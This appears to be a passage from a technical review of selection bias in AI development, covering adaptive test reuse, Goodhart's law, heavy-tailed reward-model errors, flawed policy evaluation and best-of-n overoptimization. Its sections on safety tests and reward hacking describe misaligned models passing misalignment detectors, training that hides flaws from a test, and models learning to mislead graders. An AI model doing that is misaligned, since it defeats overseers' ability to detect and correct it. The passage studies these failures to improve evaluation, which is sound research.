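Greedy acceptance lets through many changes that scored well by luck, so a stricter rule seems the obvious remedy. Rasmusen's threshold for replacing a known option also applies here. When proposals are worse than the current instruction on average, a new one should have to beat it by a margin that grows with the noise. In the pilot, rewrites after the first lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on TREC by an average of 9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Given these figures and a typical level of disagreement between two instructions, the required margin is about 12 points with 16 items and less than one point with 256.

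Hu and Tang turned this into a *Bayes gate*, which uses a pilot to calculate each proposal's expected true gain and accepts the proposal with the highest one if its expected and measured gains are both positive. They also tried *select-then-confirm*, which picks the best proposal on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.

In single decisions on 16 fresh items, the Bayes gate beat greedy acceptance by about 0.8 points per decision, mostly by accepting 8% of the time instead of 44%. Over whole runs with reused items, neither the gate nor select-then-confirm beat greedy acceptance. The gate ended 2.1 points lower on average (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, which could easily be chance. The gate did significantly worse on GSM8K, where its pilot consisted of a single run.

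A conventional significance test did worst on TREC with 16 items, where it lost 7.4 points of the gain for the 1.5B model and 12.3 points for the 7B model because it was too strict to accept the large early improvements. This suggests that the stricter rules disappointed because much of a loop's real gain comes from its first few changes, and delaying or missing one of them loses much of that gain. Later on, greedy acceptance may already be strict enough, because a new instruction has to beat the current one's lucky score. Hu and Tang tested only instructions, and mostly on small models, so the result may not hold for loops that edit code or a model's weights.

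### Auditing the final gain

A developer can measure how much a loop really gained without changing its acceptance rule. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on items that the loop had never used. With 64 items, this takes 128 extra answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-item loop needs for its own choices. The table gives the average error and the typical error, in points, of several ways to estimate the gain of 16-item loops, whose average true gain was 6.2 points.

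| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Selection scores | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection scores, shrunk by their estimated reliability | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 unused items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-item audit removed the bias but was still off by about 6 points in a typical run, as much as the gain it was measuring. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Shrinking the scores needs no extra answers and also removed most of the average bias, but it left errors of up to 8.5 points within a single setting. Shrinking also can't detect luck that the current instruction has accumulated over many rounds.

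An audit isn't always worthwhile. When the loops used 256 selection items, their own scores were typically off by 4.7 points, while a 64-item audit was typically off by 6.7.

### What reuse gives away

An audit set stays reliable only while its scores don't influence the selection loop. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing faces a test with 100 yes-or-no items. If the contestant submits 100 independent sets of random guesses, the best will score about 62 or 63%. If the contestant instead changes one answer at a time and keeps only the changes that raise the score, the score reaches 100% after about 100 submissions. On new items, the contestant would average 50% either way. With the second strategy, the contestant learns the answer to one item from each score after the first. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis* because each submission depends on earlier scores.

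A self-improvement loop is adaptive in this sense because each round starts from the previous round's winner. Three methods offer formal protection, each for something different.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tests each proposed instruction with a series of bets. The program compares the proposal with the current instruction item by item and ignores items where both are right or both are wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and, on each remaining item, bets half of its current stake that the proposal is right. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the proposal is no better than the current instruction, the bets are at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The program accepts the proposal if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first. It can check the stake after every item without weakening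 this guarantee.

Reaching 20 takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, with 40 items for selection and 120 separate items for checking. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful sentence, so removing it was a known improvement. Greedy acceptance removed the sentence but also accepted other changes, and 30 to 42% of all the changes it accepted failed to raise accuracy on the checking items. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used 18% fewer scored answers. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of items did just as well. In another experiment, where no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run and the smallest model lost 4.9 points, while PACE accepted almost no changes.

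The guarantee covers one proposal at a time, so a loop that tests 100 useless proposals could still accept up to five on average. Hu and Tang also point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the best of several proposals is picked before the test or if the items are reused in later rounds. The protection also makes PACE miss some gains. With a milder harmful sentence, worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14. In Hu and Tang's single decisions with 16 items, PACE improved accuracy by only 0.02 points per decision, while greedy acceptance lowered it by 0.47. With 128 items, PACE gained 0.43 points and greedy acceptance gained 0.50.

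*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a reusable holdout. The analyst works freely with a training set but can consult the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares the average of a model's score, or of any other measurement, on the two sets. If the averages are close, the program only confirms this. If they differ, the analyst has overfitted, and the program returns the held-out average with random noise added. A confirmation reveals very little about the held-out items, so the analyst can ask an enormous number of questions.

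The number of safe questions grows exponentially with the number of held-out items, provided that the number of overfitted questions grows no faster than the square of the number of held-out items. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls this limit on overfitted questions the method's main restriction. It would matter in a self-improvement loop that used its selection set as the training set, because almost every instruction chosen on 16 items would look overfitted and count toward that limit. A developer with 64 held-out items also can't work out from these growth rates how many questions are safe.

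In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a public leaderboard for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and adjust their entries to the scores. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the yes-or-no test, changing one answer moves the score by one point, so with a margin of three points the contestant would learn nothing from changing one answer. Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed score stays close to the true quality of each team's best entry, however the team chooses its entries. The method also worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

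The Ladder needs many test items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number grows roughly as M/ε³, where ε is the permitted error and M is the number of accounts a participant controls. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for a single test of one model. A participant with ten accounts gets ten times as much feedback, so the organiser needs ten times as many items. The Ladder also doesn't show real improvements smaller than the margin.

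| | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of accepting one given proposal that is no better | Small real gains, especially with few items |
| Reusable holdout | The error in answers to many adaptive questions | Sparse, noisy feedback and a limit on overfitted questions |
| Ladder | The error in the displayed score of each team's best entry | Many more items, and no feedback on small gains |

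PACE helps a developer decide whether to keep a change, but it doesn't make the winner's score accurate, so the developer still needs unused items to report the gain. The reusable holdout and the Ladder protect the score's accuracy and leave the decision to the developer. They are most useful when the developer has to consult the same items hundreds of times and can't get new ones.

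## Selecting on a flawed proxy score

Fresh test items, reusable holdouts and stricter acceptance rules reduce the effect of luck on a score. They don't remove systematic error, so selection still favours the candidates that the measure overrates.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers.

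### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Regressional Goodhart* is closest to the optimizer's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height is only imperfectly related to ability, so the tallest player is probably not the best.

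*Extremal Goodhart* happens when selection reaches scores so unusual that the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model. If longer answers were always better in its training examples, the model may learn that longer is always better and give high scores to answers that are far too long.

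*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. Long answers may have been better only because well-informed writers had more to say. Padding a poor answer makes it longer but no more informative.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward. A capable AI model might similarly learn to mislead its grader. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this.

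The first two mechanisms need only selection among existing options, as when a developer picks one of 20 finished checkpoints. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene, for example by training a model to raise its score. Such training can create high-scoring policies that no ordinary training run would have produced.

### What a proxy score predicts

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the regressional case. Let the true values μ be normally distributed across candidates, with mean m and standard deviation s. The proxy score P adds an error that is independent of μ and normally distributed, with mean c and standard deviation e. If c is positive, the grader is too generous on average. As before, r = s² / (s² + e²). The expected true value of a candidate with score x follows in four steps:

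1. Consider the quantity D = μ − r × P.
2. The covariance of μ and P is s², because the error is independent of μ. The variance of P is s² + e², and r times that is also s². So the covariance of D and P is zero.
3. D and P are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent. Learning the score therefore doesn't change the expected value of D, which is m − r × (m + c).
4. Adding r × x back gives the expected true value:

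E[μ | P = x] = m + r × (x − m − c)

This is the earlier formula for a noisy test, with an extra term for the grader's average generosity. But here e is how much the grader's errors vary between candidates, so marking more items with the same grader won't reduce it.

For example, suppose candidates truly solve 60% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the grader overstates scores by 3 points on average, also with a standard deviation of 2. The reliability is 0.5. A candidate that scores 71% has an expected true value of 60 + 0.5 × (71 − 63), or 64%. One that scores 75% has an expected true value of 66%. On average, two of the four extra points are real improvement and two are overstatement.

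The expected true value in this formula always rises with the score, since r is positive. Stronger selection therefore never lowers the expected true value, although that value falls short of the score. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because a developer who knows r can use Bayes' rule to predict the shortfall.

The rise doesn't require exactly normal errors. Gao and colleagues prove that if the true values are normal, the formula is nearly right for any error confined to a narrow range. More generally, the expected true value can't fall as the score rises if the errors are independent of the true values and have a *log-concave* density, one whose logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and uniform densities are both log-concave.

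So if true quality falls as a developer selects harder, something else must be the cause. Gao and colleagues saw such a fall when they optimized against learned reward models. They concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved, and they attributed the fall mainly to the extremal kind.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

The assumptions can fail when very large errors are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that with normal distributions, a very high score usually combines a fairly good candidate with a fairly large error, because two moderately unusual events are more likely together than one extremely unusual event. With heavy tails, a very high score is more likely to come from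 one huge value. If the errors have heavier tails than the true values, that huge value is nearly always an error.

The next table compares two graders. True values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both graders' errors are independent of the true values, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.73. The first grader's errors are normal, and the second's follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. An error of +10 or more occurs about once in 250 million candidates with the first grader and about once in a thousand with the second.

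| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The second grader is better for ordinary scores because its typical errors are smaller. But above a score of about 3, a higher score indicates a worse candidate. Trying more candidates can therefore lead to a worse choice. The best-scoring of 50 candidates has an expected true value of roughly 0.8, compared with roughly 0.4 for the best-scoring of 900, because the larger group is more likely to contain an enormous error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the top scores are negatively correlated with the goal.

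Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the result for a developer who accepts any candidate that scores above a threshold t. They assume that errors and true values are independent, that the errors are *subexponential* (a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed), and that, as t grows, the chance of a true value above t shrinks faster than the chance of an error above t, by more than a factor of t. Under these assumptions, the expected true value of an accepted candidate approaches the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises, which is what random selection would give. If the errors have tails lighter than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

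"Catastrophic" sounds worse than what the theorem describes. A reader of the forum post objected that ending up no better than before isn't very bad, and one of the post's writers replied that the term was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses a skill it had learned. With independent errors, selecting above a threshold never gives a worse expected result than a random pick, because a better candidate has at least as good a chance of passing. But a company that spends heavily on selection and gets an average model has wasted its money, and an average model may not be safe to use.

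Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in training. Developers who train a language model against a reward model often penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that, with heavy-tailed scores, a model can raise its average score a lot with very little KL divergence by producing an output with an enormous score on rare occasions. In the t-distribution above, giving scores over 1,000 a total probability of one in a thousand raises the average by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. With normal scores of the same spread, the same rise requires a KL divergence of at least 0.375.

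Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models for heavy-tailed errors. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model. Its scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed total score suggests light-tailed errors without proving it.

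Scores with a fixed range, such as the share of test items solved, can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. Unlimited scores are more of a risk. A developer can remove the heavy tail by capping them, but the cap also hides real differences between scores beyond it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so capping the agent's rewards removes its incentive to seek the largest gains and avoid the largest losses.

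### When the error depends on the candidate

The results so far assume that the error is independent of the true value. Without this assumption, selection can be worse than picking at random, even if the scores are unbiased for every candidate. Suppose half of a developer's candidates are simple policies that truly earn 60 points and always score 60. The other half are complicated policies that truly earn 50 points but are hard to grade, so half of them score 70 and half score 30. Each type's average score equals its true value. A random pick is worth 55 on average, but the top-scoring candidate is always a complicated policy worth 50.

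This pattern is plausible. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that more complicated plans probably vary more in their true value and are harder to evaluate. A review published with the post calls independence implausible for the cases that people worry about most. A human expert may judge ordinary proposals well, but the expert's error on a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation would not be an ordinary random error.

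Kwa and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which more accurate scores make selection worse. Suppose true values are normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2. Stronger selection then raises the expected true value without limit. But if the errors are removed for every candidate whose true value is more than one standard deviation from the average, extreme scores come almost entirely from middling candidates with large errors, not from the best candidates. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected true value then falls to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because middling candidates with higher true values need smaller errors to pass, but stronger selection still stops bringing further gains.

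The reward models they tested seem to have light tails, so they think dependent errors also explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Pushing a policy toward large errors may trigger features in the reward model that people dislike. They call for more research and note that the reward models Gao and colleagues used could simply have had heavier tails.

### Why separate data can fail

Developers sometimes have to evaluate a policy by predicting what would have happened under it. This is common outside AI, such as when a government wants to know whether a new rule for assigning refugees to cities would help more of them find work. Historical records show how each refugee did in one city, but not how they would have done elsewhere. Analysts often train a model to predict the missing outcomes, use it to find a good rule, and then use the same or a similar model to estimate how much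 the rule would help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this *model-based evaluation* and argue that it can show large gains that don't exist.

The ordinary optimizer's curse is part of the problem, because the chosen rule takes advantage of random errors in the predictions. The usual remedy is *sample splitting*, which means training one model to choose the rule and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues show that this isn't enough. If R(x, t) is the expected error of the evaluating model for a person of type x who receives treatment t, then

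expected estimate = true value + average of R(x, t) over the choices that the rule makes

Sample splitting prevents the rule from exploiting the second model's random errors. But both models may be wrong in the same direction for the same cases, and a rule that favours those cases will score well under both.

In a stylised example of how bad this can get, a treatment can have any strength between 0 and 1. Its benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the strength goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at full strength. The analysts fit a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from an experiment that assigned strengths uniformly at random.

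1. The best-fitting line predicts a benefit of 99.5 times the strength.
2. The line is typically off by only about 5.8 points across all strengths, so it looks accurate.
3. The analysts choose full strength, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5. The true benefit is 0.
4. They fit a second line to a separate, equally large set of data. It is the same line, so it confirms the prediction.

Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they argue that real problems, with many treatments and many facts about each person, give the optimizer far more opportunities to exploit errors. More flexible models don't solve the problem. Analysts usually *regularize* these models, restraining their predictions to prevent overfitting. The resulting errors are small on average but larger where data are scarce, and an optimized rule may put many people in those cases.

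Bastani and colleagues tested this with a simulation of refugee placement in which no rule could do better than random assignment. Model-based evaluation still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real placement methods range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method would have produced similar estimates even if the published gains were false, but it doesn't show that they are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the teams behind the published estimates produced new ones without this method, which Bastani and colleagues accept as rigorous evidence of a gain.

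The practice is widespread. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science*, used a language model to screen 875 results and read the 111 most promising papers. In 55 of them, the researchers estimated a model, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 evaluated the decision with the same model they had used to choose it. Only four trained an evaluation model on separate data. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately, but the example above shows that accurate prediction is no protection.

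The analyst can instead use only real outcomes. If an experiment assigned two treatments at random with equal probability, the analyst can take the people who received the treatment the new rule would have given them and count each one twice to represent the whole group. This method, *inverse probability weighting*, is unbiased if the analyst uses fresh data. But it discards most of the data when there are many treatments. If people were assigned among 100 cities with equal probability, only about one record in a hundred would match the rule's choice.

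AI developers are in a better position than the analysts when they can run the chosen policy on new tasks and check its answers, because they observe real outcomes. A developer who relies on a reward model for the final score is closer to the analysts' position. Scoring the policy with a second reward model, trained on separate human judgements, removes the luck in the first one's training data. But if both models have learned to score long answers higher, the second will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

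### Choosing a gain that a later test can confirm

Bastani and colleagues also describe research, including their own 2025 work, on inference-aware policy optimization. The aim is to find the policy most likely to show a statistically significant improvement in a later, unbiased test, instead of the one with the highest expected gain.

For example, policy A has an expected gain of 5 points, which the later test can measure with a standard error of 4. Policy B has an expected gain of 4 points and a standard error of 1.5, perhaps because it is closer to the historical policy, so more of the old records apply to it. A has about a 24% chance of a statistically significant result and B about 76%. Choosing B gives up one expected point for a much better chance of confirming a gain.

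The method seems sensible for a company that must justify a change to a regulator or a sceptical client. It makes less sense if nobody needs the proof, because the expected gain is smaller. It also can't correct a biased final test. A policy chosen because a flawed grader is likely to approve it will still have the grader's flaws.

### Selecting on a safety test

Safety tests often give a pass or a fail, which changes how selection works. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 forum post, gives a simple example. A developer has a list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, one that really pursues the goals its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. A safety test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model from a random idea, tests it, discards it if it fails, and repeats until one passes.

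Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass, so a passing model is aligned half the time. If the attempts are independent, this holds however many models fail first, because the first model to pass is a random draw from all the models that would pass.

More attempts do make the developer more likely to end up with a misaligned model that has passed. With a single attempt, this happens 9% of the time, and no model passes 82% of the time. With up to 20 attempts, the test is just as informative, but a model almost always passes, and the developer ends up with a misaligned one 49% of the time.

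If a developer takes the first checkpoint that passes a threshold, its score will still tend to be too high, but the overstatement won't grow with the number of candidates, as it does when the developer takes the highest score. In the earlier example of checkpoints with an average true success rate of 60%, the overstatement from taking the highest score grew from 3.5 points with 20 candidates to 6.2 points with 1,000. If the developer instead took the first checkpoint to score at least 65%, its score would be about 3.8 points too high on average, however many checkpoints had failed first.

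The assumption that attempts are independent is strong, as a comment on the post points out. Alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a critical reply, adds that all the ideas will come from the same community, or even the same people. Each failure should then lower the developer's estimate of how many ideas work. Suppose that either 19% of ideas work or only 1% do, with equal probability. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes after ten failures has only about a 25% chance.

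The test's error rates matter even more. *Calibrating alignment evals*, another forum essay, argues that a 97% pass rate means little unless developers know the test's sensitivity, the share of flawed models it catches. If the test in the example caught 60% of misaligned models instead of 90%, a passing model would be aligned only 20% of the time. If it caught 99%, the figure would be 91%. Developers can estimate sensitivity by deliberately training flawed models and seeing how many fail, although such models may be easier to catch than naturally flawed ones.

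### Training against the test

A developer could also use the test during training, by penalising the model whenever it fails. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this will probably make the test useless. It assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes, so training can make a small change that hides the problem without fixing it. Nearly all misaligned models will then pass, and a passing model has only a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without the test.

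The post compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a sentence into French and gives the money to the first who can. The other puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize. A correct answer is evidence of speaking French in the first case but almost none in the second, because anyone who sees the poster can look up the translation.

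*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* accepts that training usually makes a test less informative, but argues that it can also produce more aligned models in the first place. The reply uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds, where odds of 1 to 9 mean a probability of 10%:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

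Training against the test usually lowers the ratio in brackets, but it may raise the odds before the test. The table shows how these two effects can offset each other.

| Situation | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test used only at the end | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Training makes the test useless and changes nothing else | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
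| Training makes the test useless but produces more aligned models | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Aligned models are rare and the test is weak | 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% |

The third row beats the first, so the claim that developers should never train on a safety test is too strong. The reply suggests that training on such a test might help most early on, when a model is too weak to fake its answers and its values are still forming. But neither post reports experiments, and the 60% in the table is only an illustration. Training that makes the test useless would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50% to beat saving the test for the end. The developer could then check whether that had happened only with another test unaffected by the training.

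In practice, the choice may depend on how many training runs the developer can afford. The developer in the example needs between five and six runs on average to get one pass, and the reply points out that a run could cost billions of dollars. A developer who can afford only one run can't throw away a model that fails, so increasing the chance that the first model is aligned may matter more than keeping the test informative. For a developer who can afford many runs, the reply recommends testing training ideas on disposable models and then using the best one. But if the developer keeps choosing ideas by their results on one test, the search becomes adaptive, and an idea may win partly because it produces misaligned models that the test fails to catch.

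## Best-of-n sampling against a reward model

Best-of-n sampling selects among single responses instead of whole policies. A developer who uses it leaves the model's weights alone and runs a short procedure on each prompt:

1. Draw n independent responses from the model.
2. Score each one with a reward model.
3. Send the user the highest-scoring response and discard the rest.

A developer who picks one of 20 checkpoints faces the optimizer's curse once per release, but one who uses best-of-n sampling faces it on every prompt. Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt and the reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so the reliability is 0.5. If both are normal and independent, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores 2.5 above the average response but is only 1.25 better, on average. Because this bias recurs on every prompt, the average score over a thousand prompts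 is a very precise estimate that is 1.25 too high.

Errors that all n candidates share, such as a tendency to overrate legal answers, again don't affect the choice, but errors that differ between candidates do. Scoring a response twice doesn't reveal them, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time.

### How far selection moves the model

As n grows, the chosen responses become less like the model's ordinary output. Researchers measure this change with the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen responses and the original one. For best-of-n, it has a simple formula, with log meaning the natural logarithm:

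KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking the responses:

1. Let u be a response's percentile among all the responses the model might give, ranked by proxy score, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale.
2. The highest of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Its density is therefore n × u^(n−1).
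3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the chosen responses, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).
4. For the highest of n responses, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

The divergence is 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Going from n = 4 to n = 60,000 takes 15,000 times as many samples but raises the divergence only about 16-fold. The density in step 2 is never more than n, so best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. With n = 60,000, a response that the model gives once in a billion attempts would appear in at most about one in 17,000 best-of-n outputs.

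The formula is exact only if the model never gives the same answer twice. If it gives one of two answers to a question, each half the time, the true divergence can't exceed 0.69, however large n is. Long answers rarely repeat, so the formula is very accurate for them.

### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

To see how much of the reward model's score is real, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of selected responses, which is expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold reward model, a large model whose scores count as the truth. Their experiment had four steps:

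1. They took a reward model with 6 billion weights from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, as the gold model.
2. A language model with 1.2 billion weights wrote pairs of responses to prompts, and the gold model's scores decided which response in each pair was better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights.
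4. They ran best-of-n against each proxy and scored the winning responses with the gold model.

They set the gold scale so that the original model's average response scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

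where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The next table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. Most of the gain comes early, and the decline after the peak is slow because d grows slowly with n.

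Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact, at least for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, d × (α − β log d), which they didn't test in the same way.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for each size. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion weights, gained less from selection because its ordinary responses were already better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores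 was also almost the same.

The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, while the gold score starts out rising along a shallower line with slope α. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the slopes as regressional Goodhart, the effect of selecting for noise. If the proxy's slope were 1.5 and α were 1, a third of every proxy gain would be overstatement. They attribute the β term, which bends the gold score downwards, mostly to extremal Goodhart.

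This division is approximate. The proxy scores curve slightly, and Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for them. They also say that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, so both may contribute to the gap between the slopes.

One of their examples shows the effect on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows what best-of-n returned with a small proxy with 12 million weights.

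| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The procedure chose the right answer from ten samples but replaced it when given more. The gold model also made a mistake by scoring the pothole above the sponge. It is a substitute for human judgement, and the experiment can't detect its errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that similar reward models may share errors that people don't make, so the results may not carry over to human judges.

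Reinforcement learning against the same proxies needed far more KL divergence to reach a given score, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard the two methods optimize. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak. Developers who use reinforcement learning often collect fresh judgements and retrain the reward model during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k such rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. The extra rounds do not reduce the part of the overoptimization that they attribute to regressional Goodhart.

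### Whether a decline is inevitable

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term winner's curse, citing the auction literature, for the way true reward rises and then falls as selection increases. They define the *hacking threshold* as the point beyond which more selection lowers the true reward although the proxy reward still rises.

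If a reward model's scores track quality well except at the top, the true quality of a response at percentile u might be u × (1.5 − u), which rises up to the 75th percentile and then falls. The average quality of the chosen response is then 0.417 with one sample and peaks at 0.536 with five or six samples, the hacking threshold. With 100 samples it falls to 0.505, which is still better than with a single sample.

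Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern "inevitable" for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. Their theorem claims something weaker. It says that for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves steadily in one direction as selection strengthens or has a single turning point. Which of these happens depends on how quality changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the range:

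| Quality among the lowest-scoring responses | Quality among the highest-scoring responses | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with the score | Falls as the score rises | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls as the score rises | Rises with the score | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls as the score rises | Falls as the score rises | Steady decline |

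Only the second row is reward hacking. A reward model with independent normal errors belongs in the first row, because the expected true value of a response always rises with its score. So best-of-n makes a decline in true value inevitable only if the reward model gives higher scores to worse responses at the very top of its range. This is common in practice, but a developer has to check whether it is true of a given reward model.

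The claim of a single turning point is also too broad. If quality at reward-score percentile u is u − 1.78u² + 0.93u³, the chosen response's average quality is 0.139 with one sample, 0.149 with two, 0.141 with ten and 0.150 with 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds when quality changes direction at most once as the percentile rises. The swings in this example are tiny, but a developer who stops at the first peak can't be sure it is the only one.

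### Softer selection and HedgeTune

The obvious way to avoid the decline is to stop at the threshold. Khalaf and colleagues consider three methods, each with a setting that controls how strongly it selects.

The only adjustable parameter in best-of-n is n. *Soft best-of-n*, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier, draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). If three responses score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, a λ of 10 gives them probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%, while a λ of 2 gives 44%, 36% and 20%. At λ = 0 all the responses are equally likely, and with a very large λ the method is effectively ordinary best-of-n.

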